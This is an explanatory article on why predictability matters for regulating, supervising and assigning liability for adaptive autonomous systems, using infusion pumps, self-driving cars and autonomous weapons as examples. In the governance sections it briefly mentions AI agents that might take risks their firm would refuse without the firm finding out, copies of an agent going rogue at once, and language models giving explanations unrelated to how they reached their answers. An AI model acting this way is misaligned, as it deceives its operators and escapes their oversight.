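# Predictability as a Condition for Governing Adaptive Autonomous Systems

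## Autonomous systems that change after approval

An autonomous system selects and carries out actions without human approval of each one. Examples include driverless cars, some weapons, insulin pumps that set their own doses, and language-model agents that send email or buy things for their users. Many of these systems are also adaptive, meaning that their behaviour in a given situation can change after approval through learning, memory, updates or interaction. This complicates governance, which means setting conditions on a system's use, checking that people meet them, and assigning responsibility for the results. A regulator who approves a system usually relies on some expectation of how it will behave later. Predictability is, roughly, how well anyone can form such an expectation.

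Autonomy and adaptiveness often occur together, but they are separate properties. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain a key term of the European Union's AI Act, define autonomy as some independence from human involvement. They define adaptiveness as self-learning that changes behaviour during use, so that the same input can later give a different result. A product needs some autonomy to count as an AI system under the Act, but it does not have to be adaptive. The Commission requires so little autonomy that software that turns a person's typed input into a recommendation has enough. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to the stricter sense above, describing systems that can take actions under little or no human supervision. The Commission is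 stricter about adaptiveness, since it counts only self-learning and excludes a developer's updates.

Neither word implies that a machine picks its own goals. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023), a study of safety in automated driving, uses "automation" instead of "autonomy" because some readers might think "autonomy" does imply this.

### One pump, three versions

An infusion pump delivers fluids, such as drugs or nutrients, into a patient's body in controlled amounts. Mamdani, Walker and colleagues (2026), a panel of pharmacists and informatics specialists, report in *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* that more than 70% of hospital patients receive an intravenous infusion. The first programmable pumps delivered fluid at whatever rate the nurse typed in. According to *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*,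 manufacturers added software at the end of the 20th century that compares the typed dose with a drug library, a list of safe ranges that each hospital can adjust, and alerts staff when the dose falls outside the safe range.

Three versions of such a pump could differ only in where their dose limits come from. Each would deliver any dose inside its limits without a further check by a person, and withhold any other dose until a nurse overrides the block.

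- Version one has fixed dose limits, which the hospital's pharmacists write.
- Version two has limits learned from past doses and then frozen. A machine-learning model finds patterns in old dosing records, and its developer stops the learning before the pump goes on sale.
- Version three has limits that keep being learned in use, from each new dose and each override.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the pharmacists' limit for a painkiller is 10 milligrams an hour and a nurse enters 12. Version one blocks the dose today and will still block it in five years. Version two might allow 12 for a large patient long used to the drug and block 8 for a frail one, but it will make the same decision for identical patients no matter when they arrive. Version three might block 12 on Monday and allow it on Friday, after forty overrides with no recorded harm.

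Version one is close to ordinary hospital equipment and is barely autonomous, since it only compares two numbers. The other two are hypothetical as hospital pumps, because Mamdani and colleagues knew of no AI algorithm in any smart pump. The closest real practice to version two is done by hand. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* used a neonatal intensive care unit's own medication error reports to test and adjust the limits before the pumps went into use.

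Fixed limits have not made infusion pumps safe. From 2005 through 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving the pumps. The FDA's *White Paper* (2010) counts 87 recalls in the same years, 14 of them in the most serious class, spread across manufacturers and types of pump. The reports covered more than 500 deaths, according to OHS Online's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010). An adverse event report does not establish that the pump caused the harm, and the FDA accepted that user error might explain some of the reports. But it traced many to design and engineering, and none of the faults it described involved learning. One fault, called "key bounce", made a pump occasionally register a single press of the zero key as two, which could turn a 10 into a 100. Some screens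 did not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms.

The FDA conceded that its case-by-case responses had been inadequate. In April 2010 it began asking manufacturers for more engineering detail before clearance and for tests specific to the place of use, such as a hospital or a home. It also offered to have its own experts examine pump software. According to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, manufacturers now present their evidence as a safety assurance case, an argument that links each design choice to the risk it reduces. In a pilot with 30 submissions, these cases led to more clearances and fewer withdrawn applications, though manufacturers took longer to answer the agency's questions. Inspectors visited all 20 manufacturers registered in November 2011, and the agency reports that inspection findings have improved since. It gives no comparable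 count of injuries, so the findings don't show whether fewer patients were injured.

Pumps with a settled design have continued to perform in unexpected ways. The FDA's *Update on Alert* reports that BD's Alaris pump performed outside its published ranges when hospitals used it with certain compatible tubing sets. At very low flow rates, the alarm for a blockage upstream of the pump could take up to 3 hours 44 minutes, compared with a published maximum of 2 hours 22 minutes. *FDA Updates BD Alaris Infusion Set Recall, Warns of Worse Pump Performance* (2026) describes a further notice in October 2026, which said that more testing had found some performance to be even worse. As of August, BD had reported no serious injuries or deaths from the problem.

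### Five sources of change

The most obvious way for a system's behaviour to change after approval is for it to learn during operation, as some insulin pumps already do. In May 2023 the FDA cleared the iLet Bionic Pancreas for people with type 1 diabetes. To start it, users enter only their body weight, not dosing settings. At mealtimes they describe the carbohydrates as small, medium or large, and the software sets the dose and learns over time what each person needs. The same "medium" lunch can therefore lead to different doses in the first week and the third month, and identical pumps started on the same day can come to behave differently for different users. Isaacs (2026) notes in *Diabetes Dialogue* that automated insulin systems still rely on people to announce meals and exercise.

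Stored memory and context can change what a system does while its program and learned parameters stay the same. A software agent may save notes from one session and read them before the next, so a note saved in March can change what it does in June. Deleting the note restores the old behaviour. Mamdani and colleagues propose a related approach for hospital pumps, with narrow dose limits for most patients and wider ones for groups whose diagnoses call for unusual doses of drugs such as opioids, insulin or heparin. A pump built this way could block a dose in the morning and allow it in the afternoon, running the same software, because someone had added a diagnosis to the patient's record.

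Developers also send out updates, and updating a part that doesn't look dangerous can still cause harm. In February 2024 Tandem Diabetes Care released a new version of the phone app that lets people view and partly control its insulin pump. The app could crash repeatedly, with the phone restarting it each time. The resulting Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery, which could shut the pump down and stop insulin delivery. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* records 224 injuries and no deaths by mid-April. Tandem's first correction did not fully work, and the company issued another in August.

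A fixed system can also produce different results because its surroundings have changed. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which it is later used. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) studied a widely used program that warns staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They compared the three weeks before each hospital system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained that there were too many.

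Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and the patients who remained in hospital were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* gives better evidence that a frozen model can get worse. It tested a sepsis model built on 2008–2010 records on patients admitted in 2017–2019. Among 100 intensive care patients, 11 of whom would have sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms in the later period than in 2008–2010. This is a modest decline over nearly a decade, but a missed case of sepsis is serious for the patient.

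Finally, people and other systems react to the approved system. Mamdani and colleagues cite a study in which intensive care staff faced an average of 45.5 alarms per patient per hour. Only 7.6% of the infusion pump alarms were genuine, compared with 36.2% across all devices. Staff who hear that many false alarms learn to silence them, so by a pump's twelfth month nurses may ignore a warning they heeded in the first, even though the alarm software has not changed. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes how developers and users also adapt strategically to the rules themselves, which changes what those rules achieve.

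Freezing the limits, as in version two, stops the system from learning during operation. It does not protect against a faulty update, a new kind of patient or tired nurses, and version one is also exposed to all three. Strictly, a frozen model in a changing hospital is not adaptive, because it still gives the same output for the same input, but people accountable for the results will find little reassurance in that.

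### From certainty to acceptable risk

Smith (2022), in *Up and down the Pyramid of Predictability*, argues that regulators had to give up on certainty as systems and their software became too complex for anyone to achieve it. Smith, a systems architect writing for a University of York programme on autonomous systems, starts from the simplest policy for a dangerous industry such as nuclear energy, which is to demand very high safety and be sure of getting it. Under this policy, engineers would verify every change under all conditions, trained operators would follow tight procedures, and nobody would doubt who was liable.

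Regulators set a threshold of acceptable risk that industry can realistically meet. To meet it, engineers break a system into parts they can test one at a time, keep it in surroundings they know well, look for ways it could fail, and add controls against each. They may then assemble the evidence in a safety case. The public accepts the remaining risk. A system that has met the threshold may no longer meet it if, for example, an accident reveals a hidden fault, or its owner moves it somewhere new or connects it to other equipment.

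This is a practitioner's sketch, which Smith supports more with examples than with a history of regulation. The FDA's record with pumps fits it reasonably well, as does the work of Burton and McDermid, who treat complete knowledge of a system as an unachievable ideal and look for a tolerable level of remaining risk.

According to Smith, three features of autonomous systems strain the compromise. First, they take over decisions, and the authority to make them, from people. When a pump checks whether a requested dose is dangerous, it replaces part of a clinician's judgement, and nobody may have written down everything that judgement involved. Burton and McDermid use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and the less complete specification they manage to write. Because of this gap, an engineer who tests a pump against its specification can miss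 problems that a clinician used to catch.

Developers also build these systems with data-driven techniques such as machine learning. An inspector can read a rule that caps a dose at 10 milligrams, but a pattern that a model has learned from thousands of old prescriptions is harder to inspect and may reproduce any bias in them. Testing the system's components separately also helps less when one trained component produces so much of the behaviour.

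The surroundings in which these systems operate are also open and unpredictable, however hard people try to restrict them. Smith gives the example of a patient on several pumps at once, under the care of several clinicians, in a combination that doesn't appear in the data behind any one pump. Smith adds that problems regulators used to revisit perhaps once in a decade may, in extreme cases, need an answer in close to real time.

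### Approval, supervision and liability

Governance acts at three stages, and each has its own evidence and its own powers.

Before a product goes on sale, a regulator reviews the available evidence and decides whether to approve it. For simple products, this can be a pass-or-fail test on a typical specimen. Smith (2022), in *Inside the Pyramid*, gives the example of testing the braking distance of a car taken from the production line. The iLet pump took a common American route, 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Approval covers the product as it stands, although regulators can sometimes also approve planned changes in advance.

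Supervision continues for as long as people use the product. The supervisor relies on incident reports, inspections and monitoring, and can demand a correction or a recall. Burton and McDermid describe a proposal from the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to separate supervision from approval for automated vehicles. An in-use regulator would compare accident rates with a target. One target under discussion is one hazardous event in ten million hours. If one manufacturer's cars exceeded the target rate, the regulator would work with that manufacturer, but if every make did equally badly, it would suspect the technical rules and revise them.

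Liability is decided after harm, when a court or an insurer works out who must pay. It concerns one event and one injured person, and often depends on foreseeability, meaning whether a responsible person could and should have anticipated that kind of harm. The prospect of paying may make manufacturers careful beforehand, but liability does not itself remove a dangerous product from a hospital ward. Smith notes that the Law Commissions in England and Scotland worried that people injured in accidents involving automated lane-keeping in cars may have no human to blame.

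The three pumps would give these institutions different amounts of work. An approver can read version one's limits line by line and can run version two's frozen model on as many test patients as time allows. With version three, the approver can examine the starting limits and the method of learning, but the limits that will apply next year do not exist yet. A supervisor would have to keep checking the limits on every ward where they had come to differ. If a patient died of an overdose, the court would first need to know the limit at that hour, and nobody could tell it unless the pump had kept a log.

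## What it means for behaviour to be predictable

The dose limits on version three of the pump keep changing with use. A nurse and a manufacturer could disagree about whether this pump is predictable and both be right, because they are trying to predict different things from different information. The nurse wants to know whether the pump will block the next dose, and has a screen and some experience of the ward to judge from. The manufacturer wants to know what share of doses its pumps will block next month, and can read the pumps' logs and rerun the learning software on them.

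Predictability is how well a given predictor (the person, model or method that makes the forecast) can anticipate a given feature of behaviour, over a given period and with given information. The word "predictable" is therefore incomplete unless all four are stated.

The most important part of a claim about predictability is which feature of the behaviour can be predicted, and people often leave it out. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) treats predictability as how well people can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" This covers correct results as well as errors, because a system can work exactly as designed and still do something unwanted that nobody foresaw. But the question has many possible answers. For a driverless car, an answer could list every turn of the wheel or state only that the passengers will arrive safely.

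In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prefer to predict a validity indicator, a measurable feature of the outcome such as success or safety, rather than every action. Someone who asks a language model for a marketing speech may want the wording to surprise them, but they need to know beforehand whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offensive content and sell the product.

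Zhou and colleagues consider three predictors: people, the system itself, and a separate model trained on records of past successes and failures. Language models fail more often on questions that people judge to be hard, but people make poor use of this judgement when they check the answers. A system's stated confidence can predict its success well, but OpenAI reported in 2023 that training on human preferences had made its model's confidence less accurate. A separate model can learn from the records of many systems and make its forecast without running the system.

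Some forecasts come before the system runs, and others come after it has produced an output but before the output takes effect, as when a filter checks a chatbot's reply and withholds it. The later forecast is easier, but it is no use to a regulator who has to approve or reject a product before it goes on sale.

### Unpredictability as a forecasting error

Zhou and colleagues define unpredictability as the error that remains when the best available predictor has done its best. Take a task *i*, a system *s* and a user *u*. The outcome *v* is 1 if the system succeeds and 0 if it fails. A predictor *f* looks at the task, system and user and gives a probability of success, and a scoring rule *S* turns the gap between forecast and outcome into a penalty. In slightly simplified notation, unpredictability *Q* is

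Q = min E[ S( f(i, s, u), v ) ], where the minimum runs over every predictor f in a family F.

E is the average over the tasks, systems and users found in practice. The family *F* contains every predictor that someone could build within given limits on data, memory and computing time. *Q* is therefore the lowest average penalty that any predictor in *F* can reach, and a low *Q* means a predictable system. Raising the limits can lower *Q*, and changing the mix of tasks can raise or lower it, even if the system stays the same.

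The choice of family can affect legal liability. According to Zhou and colleagues, a court should ask whether any available and diligent method could have predicted the harm, not just whether the designers did. This standard is demanding because the family then includes methods the manufacturer never thought of using.

The short formula assumes that the system has no memory, so one task does not affect the next. This fits version two of the pump, whose limits are frozen. For systems with memory, Zhou and colleagues use a longer version in which the predictor has the whole history of tasks, users, outputs and results up to a time *t*, and forecasts the outcome at *t* + *h*, where *h* is the prediction horizon. Version three needs the longer formula because its response to a dose on Friday depends on what nurses have done since Monday. A forecast made on Monday would therefore have to cover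 the nurses' actions as well as the pump's response.

A common choice for *S* is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and what happened. If a forecaster gives a trip an 80% chance of success and it succeeds, the penalty is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If it fails, the penalty is 0.64. Perfect foresight scores 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, so forecasters get the best average score by giving the probability they believe.

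### Six cars that succeed equally often

Zhou and colleagues imagine six self-driving systems, A to F, whose performance averages 62.5% across roads that vary in how winding and how foggy they are. A buyer who looked only at the average would have no reason to prefer one.

For simplicity, suppose every trip either succeeds or fails, though Zhou and colleagues also allow partial success. Suppose also that roads come in eight grades of windingness and eight of fog, with all combinations equally common. Car A completes every trip on the five straightest grades and none on the other three, whatever the fog, so it completes 62.5% of trips overall. A forecaster who knows only this average will predict a 62.5% chance of success before every trip and get a Brier score of 0.234. A forecaster who also checks on a map how winding each road is will get a score of almost 0.

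Car B is the same, except that its failures depend on fog instead of bends, so its passengers should check the weather. The failures of cars C and D depend on both, and a forecaster who measures only one will do noticeably worse than one who measures both. The failures of cars E and F follow no simple pattern. Zhou and colleagues predict failures with logistic functions, smooth S-shaped curves that convert measurements into a probability. These functions help little with E and F, even when they use both measurements.

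Car A and Car E both fail on three-eighths of trips, but only Car A's owner can tell in advance which trips will fail, and so stay at home or take a different road. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the more predictable system is better, all else being equal, and this seems right here.

Forecasts of real systems also improve when they take into account the particular agent and task. In a competition in which AI agents had to find their way to a reward, forecasts based on the overall success rate had a Brier score of 0.248, while forecasts based on the agent and three features of the task scored 0.154 (lower is better).

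### Randomness and ignorance

A predictor may score poorly because the system behaves partly at random or because the predictor is missing a pattern in the system's behaviour. Researchers call uncertainty from randomness aleatoric and uncertainty from ignorance epistemic.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate randomness with an event whose true probability is 0.7, such as heads on a biased coin. The best forecast is 0.7. Its penalty is 0.09 when the coin lands heads and 0.49 when it lands tails, so the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecast of 0.9 averages 0.25, and a forecast of 1 averages 0.30. As long as the event really is random, no amount of data or computing will bring the average penalty below 0.21.

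A forecaster's ignorance can produce a very similar score. Suppose car E fails on the same scattered combinations of fog and bends every time. The forecaster with the S-shaped curve still scores about 0.23, but somebody who had driven all 64 combinations and recorded the results would score 0. In principle, *Q* is zero if a system is fully deterministic and the family *F* contains every possible computer program. Zhou and colleagues add that finding the perfect predictor would usually be intractable.

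Engineers can get some idea of whether a forecast failed through ignorance or chance by repeating the trip under the same conditions. If car E fails every time, the forecaster was ignorant. If the results vary, the cause may be chance or something nobody recorded, such as low sun on the windscreen. The distinction matters because more measurement can remove ignorance but not real randomness.

A total can also be predictable when the single events in it are random. If 1,000 cars each make one trip a day, with an independent 0.7 chance of completing it, between about 670 and 730 will complete it on roughly 95% of days, which is a forecast an insurer could use. But the forecast depends on the trips being independent. Cars that run the same software can all go wrong at once after a bad update, as happened with Tandem's phone app for insulin pumps, and then the total is as hard to forecast as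 a single trip.

### The validity envelope

A system that always fails is perfectly predictable, because a prediction of failure is always right. Its *Q* is zero, but so is the *Q* of a system that always succeeds, so *Q* does not distinguish the two. Predictability is worth having only if the system also succeeds some of the time.

Zhou and colleagues therefore look for systems that both perform well and are predictable, and accept that designers may have to trade one for the other. In the competition mentioned above, an agent called Sparklemotion succeeded more often than one called Juohmaru but was much harder to predict. Zhou and colleagues also recommend putting predictability ahead of performance. Their mathematics shows what a designer gives up in each direction, but it does not establish this stronger claim. How much success is worth giving up depends on how much harm a surprise would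 do, which is very different for a video game and an insulin pump.

The validity envelope combines the two aims. It is the set of conditions in which a system is predictably good enough. Formally, it is the largest set of situations in which the predicted success rate is at least *ω* and the forecasting loss is at most *σ*. The success rate is only a forecast, so without the limit on loss, an overconfident predictor could put almost any situation inside the envelope.

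With *ω* at 0.95 and *σ* at 0.05, car A's envelope covers at least the five straighter grades of road. A car whose success on each road is random, with a probability of 62.5%, has no envelope. The system that always fails has none either, because it never reaches the required success rate, even though it meets the limit on forecasting loss on every road.

Taken literally, the definition sets a minimum for the average success rate across the envelope, not for each situation inside it. Car A never fails on the straighter roads, so the "largest set" can also include some winding ones until the average drops to 95%. One trip in twenty inside the envelope would then be certain to fail, and the forecaster would know in advance which one. Zhou and colleagues also describe a rule that accepts a situation only if its own forecast chance of success is above a threshold. This rule avoids the problem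 and is more sensible for anything dangerous.

Such a rule needs only a predictor and someone willing to reject tasks. Zhou and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-3, a language model from 2020, converted messy data into standard formats. A small separate model forecast GPT-3's chance of success on each task, and the researchers rejected any task with a forecast below 1%. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. The success rate rose from 55% on all tasks to 69% on the accepted ones. That is a big gain for a very lenient threshold, but somebody still needs to check the system's work because it fails about three in ten accepted tasks.

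An envelope depends on what the predictor knows as well as on the system. If a hospital buys version two of the pump but has no record of its patients' previous opioid use, it cannot tell which patients fall inside an envelope that depends on that history, even if the manufacturer has drawn the envelope carefully.

### Landmines and chess programs

In *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), the International Committee of the Red Cross distinguishes two kinds of predictability. Predictability in the narrow sense is knowledge of the process by which a system carries out its task, and predictability in the broad sense is knowledge of the outcome. The paper uses landmines as an example. A working landmine is highly predictable in the narrow sense because it goes off when anything above a certain weight presses on it. But it has very little predictability in the broad sense, since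 whoever lays it doesn't know who will step on it or when. States banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, after the weapons had harmed large numbers of civilians.

The ICRC finds the same combination in some loitering weapons, which circle over an area until they detect a particular type of radar signal and then dive on its source. The user knows what will set off the attack, but not which radar the weapon will hit, when it will strike, or whether civilians will be nearby.

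Chess programs are the other way round. A strong program will almost certainly beat an ordinary club player, and a forecaster can predict this from the two players' ratings alone. Under the Elo system, which chess organisations use for ratings, a player rated 800 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−800/400)), or about 0.99 per game, where a win scores 1 and a draw 0.5. The best programs are rated far more than 800 points above most club players.

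A forecaster can predict that a strong game-playing program will win without being able to say which moves it will play. Anyone who could work out its move in every position could play as well as the program. The win is predictable because an enormous number of different games end in it, and the program looks for a way to win whatever the opponent does. Zhou and colleagues give a similar example from video games, where developers forecast the score of a match from the team line-ups without trying to forecast the play.

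Outcomes are relatively easy to predict in chess because the rules define a win exactly, the program's designers built it to win, and the ratings rest on thousands of earlier games. Yet an observer can predict that the program will win without knowing whether it will give up its queen on the way. Similarly, an observer can have very good grounds for predicting that an insulin pump will keep blood sugar in range, but almost none for ruling out a rare dangerous dose.

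### Predicting without understanding

Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons have long asked for systems that are both predictable and understandable, but the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) found that these terms remained unclear. Its *Mystery Machines* (2020) announced a study meant to help. That study, *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), distinguishes a predictable system, which does what people expect, from an understandable one, which acts for reasons that people can make sense of.

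Someone can predict what a system will do without understanding how it works, and the reverse is also true. A nurse who notices that a pump's blockage alarm sounds whenever one patient bends an elbow may predict the alarm correctly every time without knowing anything about pressure sensors. The engineer who designed a landmine understands completely how it works but cannot predict whom it will kill.

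Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, summarise the study's position that neither quality is static or universally measurable. How well operators can anticipate a weapon depends partly on their capacity to understand it and partly on where they use it. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' definition, but fits less well with Spazian and colleagues' description of autonomous weapons as "inherently unpredictable". If predictability depends on the predictor, behaviour is inherently unpredictable only if no possible predictor could foresee it. Some other predictor could foresee most of what a commander can't. For example, the driver of a truck heading for a minefield knows where the truck is going, although the person who laid the mines does not.

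UNIDIR's announcement of Holland Michel's follow-up report, *Known Unknowns* (2021), warns against relying on two further expectations that are easy to confuse. One is that a system will perform as well in use as it did in testing, and the other is that somebody can foresee its individual failures. According to the announcement, conflict rarely resembles the test conditions, and some failures are both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. A commander can therefore be sure that a weapon will eventually fail without knowing when or how.

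The infusion pump keypad that turned a 10 into a 100 had almost no autonomy, yet its makers evidently did not foresee the fault. This suggests that Holland Michel overstates the case in regarding autonomous systems as unique in how widely and unforeseeably they can fail.

### Five properties that resemble predictability

A deterministic system always produces the same output from the same starting state and input. This helps forecasters only if they know the state and input and can work out the result in time. The ICRC points out that even software built entirely from fixed rules can have unpredictable effects, because the software is complex and its surroundings vary. A biased coin, by contrast, is random on every toss, but anyone who knows the bias can forecast the number of heads in a thousand tosses fairly closely.

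A consistent system behaves the same way from one occasion to the next, but its errors can still be hard to predict. If a monitor for blocked tubes has broken and never sounds, anyone can predict its silence. Predicting when the silence is a mistake requires knowing which tubes are blocked, which is what the monitor was meant to detect. Zhou and colleagues make this point about a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) that gives every item the same label. Its output is easy to predict, but predicting its errors means solving the original sorting problem. Conversely, a chatbot that words its answer differently each time is inconsistent, but its accuracy is completely predictable if the answer is always right.

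The ICRC uses "reliability" to describe how often a system fails. A landmine that always goes off under the right weight is reliable, but nobody knows in advance who its victims will be. Car A is unreliable because it fails on 37.5% of its trips, but a passenger with a map knows which trips will fail.

Explainability concerns why a system did something, and the explanation usually comes afterwards. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot that fails to bring a parcel. Engineers may be able to explain the failure fully the next day, but that doesn't help a customer who wanted to know before the delivery whether to rely on the robot. A language model can also produce a plausible, human-sounding explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

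Forecasts can also be good when explanations are poor. Before training a new language model, developers can estimate its average error from its size and the amount of data and computing power, without being able to explain any particular answer it will give. It is an open legal question whether such forecasts are good enough for decisions about the use of force. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black*, a discussion of AI and the law of armed conflict, asks whether acceptable test results are a sufficient basis for "explaining" outcomes, or whether a system that nobody can explain is unlawful to use. According to *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a study of transparency in military AI, the word "transparency" covers explainability, predictability and reliability, so a government that asks for transparency might get an explanation when it needed a forecast.

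Controllability, the ability to stop or redirect a system, is separate from predictability. A passenger with a working stop button has some control over a driverless car without knowing where it will turn next, while astronomers can predict an eclipse decades ahead but cannot prevent it.

A stop button's usefulness depends on how well a supervisor can predict the system's behaviour. The ICRC notes that stopping a car immediately can cause harm if it is travelling fast on a busy road, and that an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. To intervene well, a supervisor has to predict what the system will do if left alone and what will happen if it is interrupted, while there is still time to act. Air defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before their operators could switch them off.

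## The argument that governance requires predictability

A hospital that puts version three of the pump on a ward has to decide to do so before anyone has seen the limits the pump will learn. If a patient later dies of an overdose, the family will ask whether the hospital or the manufacturer should have seen it coming. Cases like this support the view that people cannot govern what they cannot predict. The argument has four premises:

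1. Governing before harm occurs means choosing the conditions of a system's use by their expected results.
2. People can estimate those results only if somebody can predict the relevant behaviour.
3. It is fair to hold people responsible for harm only if they could foresee and control it.
4. Adaptation makes behaviour less predictable than regulators and courts need it to be.

If all four premises are true, regulators cannot set sensible conditions for adaptive autonomous systems, and courts cannot fairly blame anyone for the harm these systems do. A government that accepted the argument might ban the systems or require manufacturers to stop them from adapting.

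The argument depends on which forecasts count as "relevant". A regulator almost certainly needs some forecast of how many patients a pump will injure each year. It is plausible that nobody can forecast each dose of a pump that keeps learning, but that is a different forecast. The argument works only if adaptation makes the injury forecast unreliable too.

### Setting conditions before harm occurs

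Suppose a hospital gives 100,000 doses of a painkiller a year and has to choose a limit for its pumps (the figures here are invented). Its pharmacists expect a limit of 10 milligrams an hour to let through 2 dangerous overdoses and leave 400 patients in pain while a nurse arranges an override. They expect a limit of 14 to let through 9 overdoses and leave 100 patients waiting. With these forecasts, the hospital can weigh sparing 300 patients some pain against 7 more overdoses instead of guessing. For version three, which learns its limit, the pharmacists would have to forecast the results of that learning, and it might settle on 10 in one ward and 14 in the next.

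*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence on forecasts in UK rules for online platforms and financial services, in data protection law and in the EU's AI Act. All rely on firms to identify risks, put safeguards in place, watch for failures and correct them. Staff who can't tell what an AI agent might do will struggle to identify the risks or choose the safeguards. Correcting failures is also harder, because an agent built on a language model gives no reliable account of why it acted. Reed and colleagues fear that firms will complete the paperwork without controlling anything.

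A forecast of how often a system malfunctions may not be enough either. Taddeo and colleagues point out that a system can work as designed and still do something unwanted, so a test that counts only malfunctions will miss some of the harm. Beck and colleagues (2023), quoted in Zhou and colleagues' *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, call predictability "a prerequisite for effective human control" of AI. Without it, a supervisor's presence may only create a false sense of security.

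Some conditions, however, limit the damage without anyone having to predict what the system will do. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, describes one in *Data protection and privacy risks*, in which a person lets an agent make purchases up to a certain amount and requires it to ask permission above that. If the agent can spend at most £50 a month in total, its owner can lose no more than that each month on purchases, whatever the agent buys. A £50 limit on each purchase would not cap the monthly loss, because the agent could make hundreds of small purchases. The owner still has to predict that the bank will enforce the limit, but that is far easier than predicting what the agent will do.

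Governments can also ban a product, which takes much less foresight than approving one. They banned anti-personnel mines without needing to know which civilians the mines would kill. But people also lose the benefits of a banned product, and for insulin pumps that loss would be serious. Forecasts are therefore needed most for products that people want to keep using.

A few duties don't depend on expected results. According to the ICO, people in the UK have the right to contest important automated decisions about them and to ask for a human to intervene. These rights apply however well the system performs.

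### Dogs, employees and markets

Long before software, people governed unpredictable things with rules that did not require anyone to have predicted the harm. Under the traditional common law of England and the United States, the keeper of a tiger must pay for injuries it causes, however carefully the keeper guarded it. The owner of a dog must pay without proof of carelessness only if the owner knew that this particular dog was dangerous, although many American states now make owners pay for a first bite as well.

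Both rules rest on knowledge, either of tigers in general or of one dog's past. A new kind of software agent belongs to no familiar category. Its past may be short and, if it is adaptive, a poor guide to what it will do next.

Employees are a closer comparison, because employers give them goals and let them work out the details. Financial firms and other regulated businesses already answer for what their staff do, and regulators could treat agents as staff. Reed and colleagues object that agents are harder to predict than employees because they do not reason as people do. An agent may mistake a correlation for a cause. It may also accept risks that the firm would refuse, and the firm may not easily find out. A manager can imagine what a tired or greedy clerk might do with a task much more easily than what a language model might do.

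Reed and colleagues nevertheless end up close to the comparison they criticise. For activities with no agreed measure of performance, they suggest that an AI system should do at least as well as a person would in the same situation, as judged by human experts. They argue that firms already accept that an employee might go rogue and will have to accept the same of agents. This approach is workable for a single agent doing a job that people also do, but it is less reassuring when a firm runs a thousand copies of the agent, because the copies could all go rogue at once, which a thousand employees would seldom do.

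Financial regulators require banks to hold enough capital to survive losses, and exchanges stop trading when prices fall too quickly. Neither measure involves predicting individual trades, but both depend on forecasts of how large losses might be and how fast they might come.

The three comparisons show that governance does not require predicting every act. But in each case, the people in charge can predict something: that tigers attack, roughly what motivates a clerk, or how much a bank could lose in a bad week. Anyone who wants to govern software agents the same way has to say what can be predicted about them.

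### Foresight, control and blame

Most people would not blame a driver for hitting a child who ran out from behind a van if nobody could have stopped in time. *Locating fault for AI harms* (Fraser and Suzor, 2025) applies a similar idea to AI. Reed and colleagues summarise it as saying that accountability is coherent only if the responsible party has knowledge and control at the same time.

The people who build or use an AI agent rarely know both its weaknesses and how it will be used. A developer knows some of its model's weaknesses but not that a bank in Frankfurt will use the model to assess loans. The bank knows its customers but may never hear about the weaknesses if the developer treats them as confidential. Other companies may also have adapted the model before it reached the bank. If the agent then does something unexpected that harms a customer, it is hard to trace the harm to any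 one person's decision. Reed and colleagues call this an "accountability gap".

Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, makes the more radical claim that negligence law ceases to function where most errors are unforeseeable. Negligence law makes people pay for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, which means guarding against harm they could foresee. People use AI because it finds patterns they cannot find themselves, so Selbst argues that it is almost a tautology that its errors will be unforeseeable. Selbst is writing mainly about people who use AI to help them decide, such as doctors, but the argument would apply at least as well to systems that act alone.

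The argument moves too quickly from hidden patterns to unforeseeable errors. The owner of car A, which fails on winding roads, can foresee the failures from a map without understanding how the car perceives the road. The accountability gap is also partly a failure to share information, which has little to do with adaptation. A bank could refuse to buy a model unless the developer disclosed its known weaknesses. Reed and colleagues note that UK financial rules already push firms to write similar terms into outsourcing contracts. They expect AI suppliers, however, to resist promising what an agent will do.

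Courts can also require less foresight. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines a hospital agent that wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, causing the patient's death. The developer will describe the death narrowly, as the result of a strange chain of events that nobody could have expected, while the family will describe it broadly, as a death caused by a scheduling agent's mistake. Abungu wants courts to prefer the broad description and ask whether the category of harm was foreseeable. Two other legal scholars, Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch, have made similar proposals.

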